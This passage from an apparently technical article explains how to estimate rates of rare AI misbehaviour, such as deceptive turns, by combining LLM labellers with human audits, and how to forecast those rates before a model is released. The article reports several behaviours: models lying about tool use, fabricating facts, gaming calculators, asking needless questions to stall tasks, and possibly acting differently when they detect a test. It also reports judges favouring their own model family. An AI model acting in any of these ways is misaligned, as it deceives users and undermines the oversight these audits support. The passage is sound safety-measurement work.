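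The design would still be much better if the screen works. Suppose only 12 of the 395,400 remaining turns are deceptive. The standard error over repeated audits would then be about 12, less than half the original 25.6. In about nine audits out of ten, readers would find none of those 12 turns and the estimate would be slightly low. In most of the others, they would find one, which would add 33 per 100,000 to the estimate.

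The estimate is unbiased even if the second screen misses positives, because people also read a random sample of low-scoring turns. However, the developer can claim a narrow interval only by assuming that few positives escaped both the labeller and the screen.

Turns that the labeller flagged provide a partial check on the screen. Suppose 162 of the 180 confirmed flags also score above the cut-off, so the screen catches 90% of the positives that the labeller caught. If it also catches 90% of those the labeller missed, there are about 10 more positives, or 2.4 per 100,000, outside the high-score group in addition to the estimated 88 within it. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

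But the check assumes that the turns the labeller missed are no harder than average for the screen to catch. That is doubtful if both are language models, because they may make the same mistakes. If the screen caught only 30% of the labeller's misses, the true rate would be about 163. The assumption is easier to defend if the screen uses different evidence, such as tool logs.

Scores can also change when someone updates the screen. Dobi and colleagues handle this at Pinterest by computing the estimate with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, and only the width of the interval should change noticeably.

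### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers usually start from a simple random audit, with no separate groups. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, published in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), combines many model predictions with a few reference labels. For a rate, the estimate is:

estimate = mean of f over all N items + mean of (y − f) over the n audited items

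Here f is the labeller's label and y is the reference label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. This is the audit correction from the discussion of incomplete definitions, and its second term is called the rectifier. Suppose people read 4,300 randomly chosen turns and mark five as deceptive, while the labeller flagged six. The audited turns have a flagged rate of 139.5 per 100,000 and a positive rate of 116.3, so the estimate is 150 + (116.3 − 139.5), or about 127.

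When the behaviour is rare and the labeller's precision is below 50%, this method gives a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. For rare behaviours, the variance of the rectifier is proportional to the number of disagreements between the labeller and the humans, which are false flags and misses. The variance of the human-only estimate is proportional to the number of positives, which are correct flags and misses. Misses appear in both, so the method is noisier whenever false flags outnumber correct ones.

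Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a tuning parameter, λ:

estimate = mean of y over the audit + λ × (mean of f over all items − mean of f over the audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the labeller. When N is much larger than n, the variance is lowest at:

λ = covariance of y and f / variance of f

For yes-or-no labels, this ratio equals precision minus the miss rate, which is almost exactly 0.6 in the running example. The estimate from the 4,300 random turns would then be 123 instead of 127. But the analyst has to estimate λ from the audit, and six flagged turns are far too few to do that reliably.

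### Known selection probabilities

Both formulas give every audited turn the same weight, so they would be wrong for the developer's audit, in which people read half of the flagged turns and only 1% of the others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow for unequal sampling in a method they call design-based supervised learning. It gives each item a corrected label:

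corrected label = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

R is 1 if a person read the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the design selected the item for reading. The term g is a prediction of the reference label. It can be the labeller's own label or the output of a model trained on the audit that also uses other information about the item. With such a model, the analyst splits the data so that no item's reference label is used to train the model that predicts it.

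With the labeller's label as g, the running example works out as follows:

| Turn | Number | π | Corrected label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, not read | 300 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flagged, reader confirms | 180 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flagged, reader rejects | 120 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Unflagged, not read | 395,400 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unflagged, reader finds honest | 3,999 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unflagged, reader finds deceptive | 1 | 0.01 | about 100 |

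The corrected labels add up to 460, or 115 per 100,000. A rejected flag counts as −1 because it has to cancel both itself and one unread flag. The average of the corrected labels is an unbiased estimate of the rate, although individual corrected labels are meaningless.

This works only if π is known and above zero for every item. If the developer forgot how it had chosen the unflagged turns in the redesigned audit and treated all 4,000 readings as one random sample, it would estimate from the 22 positives that about 549 turns per 100,000 were missed, instead of 22 per 100,000. If the developer read no low-scoring turns, π would be zero for them, and no weighting could make the sample represent them.

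Audits of convenience samples often break these conditions. For example, reading user complaints can't correct the rate, because nobody knows the probability that a user complains about a deceptive turn. A random audit can fail in the same way if readers replace long transcripts with the next one on the list. The developer should record each turn's selection probability before anyone starts reading, and treat skipped transcripts as missing data.

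Egami and colleagues also require the whole collection to be available for sampling from the start, so auditing September's traffic doesn't guarantee an unbiased correction for October's.

### The survey versions

Survey statisticians have used the same formulas since the 1970s. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, sets them side by side and shows that prediction-powered inference for an average is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The tuned version has the same form as the generalised regression estimator, with λ in place of a regression coefficient. The general form of the difference estimator for a total is:

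estimated total = sum of predictions for everyone + sum of w × (y − prediction) for the sample

The survey weight w is 1/π, which shows the connection to Egami and colleagues' correction. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics*, a 2026 paper on these methods, notes that the estimator is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

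Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic acknowledge the survey literature but say its techniques are limited to simple quantities and don't use machine learning. The second claim isn't quite right, since survey statisticians have also used regression trees and random forests to make the predictions. Mozer credits the newer work with extending the approach to many other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, and with providing easier-to-use software.

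The survey versions help the developer mainly because they cover more complicated samples. Survey statisticians would call the running example a two-phase design, in which a large first sample gets an easy measurement and a smaller second sample gets a more laborious one. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) points to prediction-assisted methods for weighted, stratified and clustered samples. The developer needs the methods for clustered samples if several audited turns come from the same user.

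Mozer also warns that the audit may not apply if someone updates the labelling model partway through. If one version labelled the audited turns and another labelled the rest, the audit measures only the first version's errors. The developer should run a single version over all 400,000 turns and draw the audit sample from its labels.

### Comparison with Rogan–Gladen

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction when all use the same random audit. It derives each method's variance in large samples and the lowest variance that any standard method could achieve. One estimator that reaches this minimum replaces each label with the estimated chance that an item with that label is positive, then averages over all the items. In the running example, each flagged turn would count as 0.6 and each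 unflagged turn as 0.00025, which is the same as the two-group calculation. For yes-or-no labels, optimally tuned prediction-powered inference is equally precise in large samples. The untuned version is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still unless the labeller is perfect.

The first four rows of this table come from applying the variance formulas to the running example. The last row shows the developer's actual audit, for which people chose turns from each group separately.

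| Method | How the 4,300 audited turns are chosen | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | At random | 56 |
| Human labels alone | At random | 52 |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random | 45 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | At random | 38 |
| Two-group audit | 300 flagged, 4,000 unflagged | 26 |

Choosing which turns to read improves precision more than switching from the original formula to the tuned one. A random audit would contain only about six flagged turns, while the two-group audit contains 300.

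Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 items, with human labels for 1% to 10% of them. Intervals from the tuned and most efficient methods were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from untuned prediction-powered inference. When the labeller's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the narrowest ones. But the simulated behaviour was present in 10% to 90% of items, and neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeded 80%. For rare behaviours, the methods should rank in the same order in large samples, but the size of the differences may change. With only five positives in an audit, the large-sample formulas are a rough guide.

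The comparison also assumes that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the items being measured. This assumption matters more than the difference in efficiency. Suppose the developer applied prediction-powered inference to its calibration set of 2,000 honest and 100 deceptive turns. The labeller flagged 79 of these 2,100 turns, so the rectifier would be (100 − 79) / 2,100, or 1,000 per 100,000, and the corrected rate would be 1,150. Rogan–Gladen gave 128 from the same set, so it is the better choice when the developer has collected extra positives and has good reason to think the labeller's error rates carry over to the items being measured. There is little reason to use it with a random audit.

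### When the labeller saves little reading

Chen and colleagues also used people's votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, and the analysis used the real votes for a random 10% of each set. The average widths of the 90% intervals, over 1,000 random splits, were:

| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---:|
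| Tuned or most efficient methods | 27 to 30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The paper doesn't compare these intervals with intervals from the human votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, the textbook formula gives a width of 23 to 26 points. The best corrections were clearly better than Rogan–Gladen, but there is no sign that the AI judges reduced the number of human votes needed. The judges were poor at this task. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance.

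Egami and colleagues compared their method with human labels alone. They estimated how common various categories were in collections of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels and an early open model, Flan-UL2. The last column below converts their results into the number of human labels that would give about the same accuracy without the model.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Average error of human labels alone, in points | Average error of combined estimate, in points | Equivalent human labels |
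|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 78% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 135 |
| Emotion | 70% | 3.7 | 3.2 | 134 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 104 |

Using the model's toxicity labels without correction would have produced a bias of about 35 points. The correction came almost entirely from the human labels, and adding the model's labels improved the estimate about as much as four more human labels would have.

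For a rare behaviour and a random audit, a simple approximation gives the share of human reading that the labeller can save:

share saved ≈ sensitivity × precision

The saving is 47% for the developer's labeller, so 4,300 random readings combined with its labels are about as informative as 8,100 readings alone. If the behaviour were ten times rarer, precision would fall to 13% and the saving to 10%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a related result, that no correction method can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Under the approximation above, a labeller with precision below 50% also saves less than half, even if it catches every positive.

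Reading flagged turns more often can beat that limit because it no longer relies on a random audit. The developer's two-group audit is as precise as about 17,500 random readings. But people still have to search the unflagged turns for missed positives, and they have to read more when the labeller misses more. To reach a standard error of 10 per 100,000, people would have to read about 115,000 random turns without a labeller, or about 33,000 with it, including all 600 flagged turns. Perfect precision would hardly reduce the 33,000, because almost all of those readings are of unflagged turns.

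## Comparing models, periods and user groups

Developers often care more about whether a rate has changed than about the rate itself. Suppose the developer releases a new model in October, labels another 400,000 turns and finds that the flagged rate has risen from 150 to 180 per 100,000. The standard error of the difference is only 9.1 per 100,000, so chance would rarely produce a rise of 30. But when people read 300 of October's flagged turns, they confirm only 150 of them.

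| | September | October | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged rate per 100,000 | 150 | 180 | +30 |
| Precision | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Confirmed cases per 100,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| False flags per 100,000 | 60 | 90 | +30 |

The entire rise is false flags. The change in confirmed cases has a 95% interval of about −16 to +16, so a modest real change is still possible. The true rate could also have changed while confirmed cases stayed at 90. If the labeller caught 78% of deceptive turns in September and 90% in October, the true rate fell from 115 to 100.

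### When errors cancel

If the labeller has the same error rates in both months and the behaviour is rare, subtracting one month's flagged rate from the other's removes the false positives:

change in flagged rate ≈ sensitivity × change in true rate

Dividing one month by the other does not remove them. Suppose the true rate doubles from 115 to 230 and the error rates stay the same:

| Per 100,000 turns | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
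|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True rate | 115 | 230 | 115 | 2.0 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 180 | 90 | 2.0 |
| All flags | 150 | 240 | 90 | 1.6 |

Missed cases shrink the difference between two flagged rates but don't change their ratio. False flags don't change the difference, but they bring the ratio closer to 1, and the effect is severe when the behaviour is very rare. If the true rate doubled from 5 to 10, the flagged rate would rise only 6%, from about 64 to 68.

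Equal error rates can therefore hide a change, but they can't reverse its direction as long as the labeller flags positives at a higher rate than negatives. Unequal error rates can make a change appear when there was none. In the October example, a fall in specificity from 99.94% to 99.91% is enough to do this, and a validation set of a few thousand turns would not detect it.

### New versions and family resemblance

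Replacing the labeller is the most obvious way to change labelling error rates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that used a model to score proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, with the prompt and score threshold unchanged, 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed, and the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score.

An analyst also can't assume that newer versions are stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version updates on essay scoring and found that they shifted severity by different amounts and in different directions, even within one model family. A measure of scoring agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell between 4.5 and 4.6. The models ran on a hosted platform where the weights or software behind a name can change, so the labeller may change even if the model name in the code stays the same.

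Williams and colleagues faced this problem with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. They recomputed GPT-5's scores before comparing them with later models' scores, because the labellers had changed since OpenAI published the original scores. The recomputed scores were test results, and the production rates came from a separate measurement that used GPT-5 labellers throughout.

Even an unchanged labeller may treat models differently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied yes-or-no judgements, which are close to what a labeller of chat logs produces. In one test, models judged whether code would pass specific checks, and software determined the correct answers. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but it was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. A model that misunderstands a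 problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when checking, so this difference need not be favouritism.

Self-preference bias varies in size and direction. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than others', though the reference there was a vote among models. Criteria that describe something bad were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria that describe something good, which is a problem for anyone counting misbehaviour. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

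Suppose a labeller detects 78% of deceptive turns from another company's model but only 60% of those from a model in its own family. If both models have a true rate of 115 and a false-positive rate of 60, their flagged rates will be 150 and 129. The model from the labeller's own family will look 14% better even though the true rates are equal. Williams and colleagues compared only GPT-5-series models with one another, so any such bias would largely cancel if it applied equally to all of them, but it would not cancel in a comparison with Claude or Gemini.

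To test whether a judge favours its own model family, the analyst should keep the judged model fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open-weight families, none of which judged its own answers. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and all four families fell between 3.4 and 8.4. The paper also compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others. Qwen then looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because this comparison doesn't separate bias from answer quality and Qwen wrote better answers.

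Hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical evaluation, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family, so their preference for it may partly reflect familiar wording.

### Errors that follow writing style

A new model's writing style may also cause more labelling errors. Suppose the October model ends every coding reply with a detailed list of what it did. The list gives the labeller more claims to misread, and false flags on coding turns rise from 510 to 810 per 100,000. If coding makes up a tenth of traffic and other turns still produce 10 false flags per 100,000, the overall false-positive rate rises from 60 to 90 per 100,000, as in the opening example.

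In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each labelled by several crowd workers, to test whether toxicity increases further down a thread of replies. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply according to the crowd's majority labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels.

Most of the distortion came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so the share of non-toxic comments with a second-person word rose from 23% at the top to 61% six or more levels down. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and similar words and had Haiku label the comments again, the distortion fell by two-thirds. Telling Haiku that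 addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse.

The usual correction for error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula, also made the false rise larger. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones, so its Youden's index, the difference between those rates, was about 0.46. In a comparison, the formula subtracts the same false-positive rate from both sides, which cancels, and divides the remaining difference by the index. This turned Haiku's false rise of 0.93 into one of 2.02. Applying one set of error rates to both of the developer's months would likewise turn a false rise of 30 into one of 38.

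Yue and Vance prove that if the labeller does better than chance, errors unrelated to a comment's position can only shrink a trend. Only errors that vary with position can create or reverse one. Overall agreement with human labels doesn't show which kind of error a labeller makes. When seven language models each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the model that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most.

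Simple comparisons between groups also had errors. Of the 74 pairs of news sites that the crowd's labels clearly ordered by share of toxic comments, Haiku's labels reversed 16.

In a collection of dialogues between people and chatbots, second-person words such as "you" did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate, perhaps because most turns address the other party anyway. Haiku did flag turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. Analysts of chat logs therefore have little reason to worry about the word "you", but Haiku still understated a trend in those dialogues. The share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points per turn according to human labels, but by 0.52 points according to Haiku when it was shown the previous turn and asked about safety.

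### Changes in who uses the model

The developer's users may change at the same time as its model. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual queries fell from 62% to 49% of Bing Copilot tasks over six months, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. The shift came mostly from new users, since individual users' habits hardly changed.

Standardisation removes the effect of a shift in topics by applying the same topic mix to both periods. Suppose coding grows from 10% to 20% of traffic just as the new model arrives. The rates below are estimates, based on audits, of the true rates per 100,000 turns.

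| Kind of turn | Share, old model | Share, new model | Rate, old model | Rate, new model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 10% | 20% | 610 | 500 |
| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| All turns | 100% | 100% | 115 | 148 |

The overall rate rises by 29% to 148, although the new model is better at coding and no worse at anything else. With the old mix of topics, the new model's rate would be 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 60, or 104. Users do encounter deception more often, so 148 is the right figure for how much harm the product does. For comparing the new model with the old one, 104 is fairer because it holds the mix of topics constant.

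Like the weighting for missing traffic, this works only if turns within each topic are comparable. A labeller usually assigns the topics too, so mislabelled topics can distort the weights. Restricting the comparison to people who used both models would remove the effect of newcomers but overrepresent regular users.

Replaying the same prompts avoids the need for topic labels. The developer takes conversations up to a user's message, has each model write the next reply, and labels all the replies. Doing this with prompts from both periods gives four rates, shown here for the same example:

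| | Old period's prompts | New period's prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 115 | 170 |
| New model | 104 | 148 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the model, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the prompts. The new model lowers the rate by 11 on the old prompts and by 22 on the new ones. The reduction is larger on the new prompts because coding has more weight in the new mix. The overall increase of 33 therefore has no single correct split between model and prompts, and the developer should state which prompts it used.

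Williams and colleagues made part of this comparison by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from both GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's deployments. Changing the prompts changed each category's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. An effect of that size matters little for forecasts that may be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would hide most differences between two similar models.

A replay doesn't fully separate the model from its users. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and people may bring harder tasks to a model they trust more. Tools may also behave differently in a replay, so the developer should compare replays with each other rather than with live traffic.

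### How much rates move without a new model

Before attributing a change to a new model, the developer needs to know how much the rate varied under the old one. Williams and colleagues found that, at the median, rates varied more within deployments than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to accompany new models.

System prompt updates and other changes during deployments confound the comparison. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

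Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,500 a week. At a constant rate of 35 per 100,000, a behaviour would produce about five flags a week, and two such weeks would differ by a factor of two or more more than a third of the time. Williams and colleagues dropped weeks with unusually small samples, but this would not remove noise from the typical week.

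The weekly series is still useful for judging a monthly change. If September's weekly flagged rate had ranged from 120 to 190, with a large sample each week, a rate of 180 in October would be unremarkable. The standard error of 9.1 would then be misleading because it treats each month as having one fixed rate.

### Choosing a labeller after seeing the results

Analysts can also create a difference by trying several labellers and keeping the one that gives the most convenient result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's,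 and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

| Result | Share |
|---|---:|
| Wrong conclusions, best models | About 31% |
| Wrong conclusions, smallest models | About 50% |
| No real difference, but at least one labeller and prompt finds one | 94% |
| Real difference, but at least one labeller and prompt significantly reverses it | 68% |

The first two rows describe researchers who choose a reasonable model and prompt without trying to influence the result. The last two show what someone could achieve by searching for a model and prompt that give the result they want. Even when the models' labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimates of its size were off by 41% to 77% on average.

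For the 31% figure, a conclusion counted as wrong if it was statistically significant with one set of labels and not with the other, so a p-value moving from 0.04 to 0.06 was enough. Errors were most common near that threshold. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are well behind current ones. But Yue and Vance found their false trend with much newer models, and Baumann and colleagues found that labelling performance explained only a small part of the risk. Some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time.

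Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the labelling model, prompt and settings in advance and reporting every combination tested. This advice is important here because a developer would prefer to find that its new model is safer.

### A procedure for fair comparisons

1. Before seeing any results, fix the definition, the labeller's exact version, its prompt and settings, and the comparison to make.
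2. Relabel the old transcripts with that labeller, in the same batch as the new ones and in shuffled order.
3. Audit flagged and unflagged turns from each arm (each model, period or user group) separately, without telling readers which arm a turn came from.
4. Estimate the true rate in each arm from its own audit, then subtract.
5. Standardise by topic or replay the same prompts if the question is about the model.
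6. Repeat the labelling with a model from a different family, and report both results.

If the developer has deleted the old transcripts, it can run both the old and new labellers on current traffic. This shows how much the switch changes the flagged rate now, though the effect might have been different on the old traffic.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly relabelling a fixed set of human-labelled items as another check. The items never change, so any shift in their labels must come from the labeller. But for rare behaviours, the set would have to be very large or full of borderline cases to reveal a shift. If the false-positive rate rose from 60 to 90 per 100,000, a random set of 4,000 honest turns would gain only about one false flag. Relabelling all 400,000 September turns would produce about 120 extra flags, which is easy to see even without human labels.

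Freezing the labeller and relabelling old data remove differences between labeller versions, but only separate audits can show whether the same labeller makes more mistakes on one model's replies. If the developer reads 300 flagged turns from each month, it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 23 confirmed cases per 100,000. If it also reads 4,000 unflagged turns from each month and finds one missed case in each month's sample, the change in missed cases has a standard error of 35 per 100,000, so the interval for the change in the true rate is roughly −70 to +70 per 100,000. The developer can reasonably report that confirmed cases did not rise noticeably in October, but it can't yet say the same about deception as a whole.

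## Predicting rates before release and checking them afterwards

The October comparison came after users had already received the new model's replies. To get an estimate before release, a developer can replay old conversations with the unreleased model. Williams and colleagues turned such replays into forecasts, a method they call deployment simulation, and then checked the forecasts against real traffic. The procedure has five steps:

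1. Draw user messages at random from a recent model's conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a labeller for each category and label the replies. The flagged rate is the forecast.
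5. After release, run the same labellers on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

In the running example, the developer could have the October model answer 100,000 user messages from September. If the labeller flagged 180 of the replies, the forecast would be 180 per 100,000. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

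Realistic conversations matter because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real traffic or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations.

### When OpenAI made the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It forecast rates for 20 categories of behaviour in GPT-5.4, but only the first version of those forecasts came before the model's release.

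| Forecasts | When OpenAI fixed them | Real traffic at that point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | In retrospect | Already available |
| GPT-5.4, first version | 6 March 2026, before release | None yet |
| GPT-5.4, revised version | 20 April 2026, after release | Available, but the team had not looked at the outcomes |

The team made the simulation more realistic between the two versions of its GPT-5.4 forecasts. It first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, and the paper's main results use the revised forecasts. Fixing a forecast before seeing the outcome prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit, but a forecast made in April could not have informed a decision to release in March. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

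The March forecasts beat the assumption of no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, and beat estimates from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9. Neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The measurement period began on 12 March, which the paper describes as seven days after release. That implies a release on 5 March, a day before the "prerelease" forecasts. A difference in time zones could explain the discrepancy.

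### Predicting the direction of change

The study's best-known result is that simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. The comparison covers only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It is also limited to categories of disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts has no scores for other categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its key points without these restrictions.

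That leaves 13 cases, of which simulation predicted 12 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Only four of the 13 concern GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. When smaller changes are included, simulation predicted 20 of 27 cases correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 cases, and three of those were about extremism. Challenging Prompts had produced no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no direction, which counted as a miss. Simulation was right all three times, but based on little evidence. For GPT-5.4 it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is what one flagged reply and then two would give in 200,000 replies after smoothing. Without the extremism cases, simulation still looks better, but only by two cases, with 9 of 10 right compared with 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

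### Predicting the rate itself

For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The table shows rates per 100,000 turns for three categories in which simulation was closer and three in which the old rate was closer.

| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
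| Confirmation Hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in Lying About Tools was almost exactly right. But the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose.

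To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If p is the forecast and q is the observed rate, the score per turn is:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. Common behaviours carry more weight because the first term is multiplied by q. Simulation gained about as much on Lying About Tools as it lost on Fabricated Facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, so one badly simulated tool could have determined the overall result.

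Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three deployments. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error is a factor of 21 for simulation and between 5 and 6 for reusing the old rates.

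Simulation predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the categories a developer most needs to predict, but choosing them after the fact puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because they are off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not know which categories will change, so the comparison across all 20 is more relevant.

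The win over Challenging Prompts is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers converted test scores into production rates by fitting a separate line for each category to data from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies in the test, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

Some of the simulation's errors were consistent from one model to the next. It put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 when the observed rate was 56.0, and GPT-5.4's at 36.5 when the observed rate was 63.4. A developer can partly correct for this by applying the simulated change to the old observed rate:

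adjusted forecast = old observed rate × new simulated rate / old simulated rate

For harassment, this gives 54, which is much closer to 63.4. Across the nine categories of disallowed content, the adjustment would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, uses the same idea when it compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It predicted, for example, that the new model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

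### Why calculator hacking went wrong

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / observed rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / observed rate)

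The first ratio measures the effect of the conversation mix, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both simulations. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the prompts are the same as in production. The two effects can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Changing the prompts accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so a simulated browser that behaves differently could easily suppress it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a mismatch between their sampling pipeline and the one used in production, which they have since fixed.

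Chance cannot explain an error that large. OpenAI's July system card gives an approximate range for the ratio between a simulated and an observed rate when both have the same underlying value. Nine times out of ten, the ratio should be no larger than:

exp(1.645 × √(1/simulated flags + 1/observed flags))

The calculator-hacking forecast corresponds to about three flags in 200,000 replies, and the observed rate to about 246 flags in 700,000. With these counts, the formula allows for a factor of about 2.6 between the two rates. In the running example, with 150 simulated flags and 600 observed, it allows for a factor of only 1.16, so the developer could detect much smaller faults in its simulation.

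Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and call outside services that may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model shouldn't have access to live systems, where it could do the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this simulator on coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge tried to tell the real ending of each session from a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

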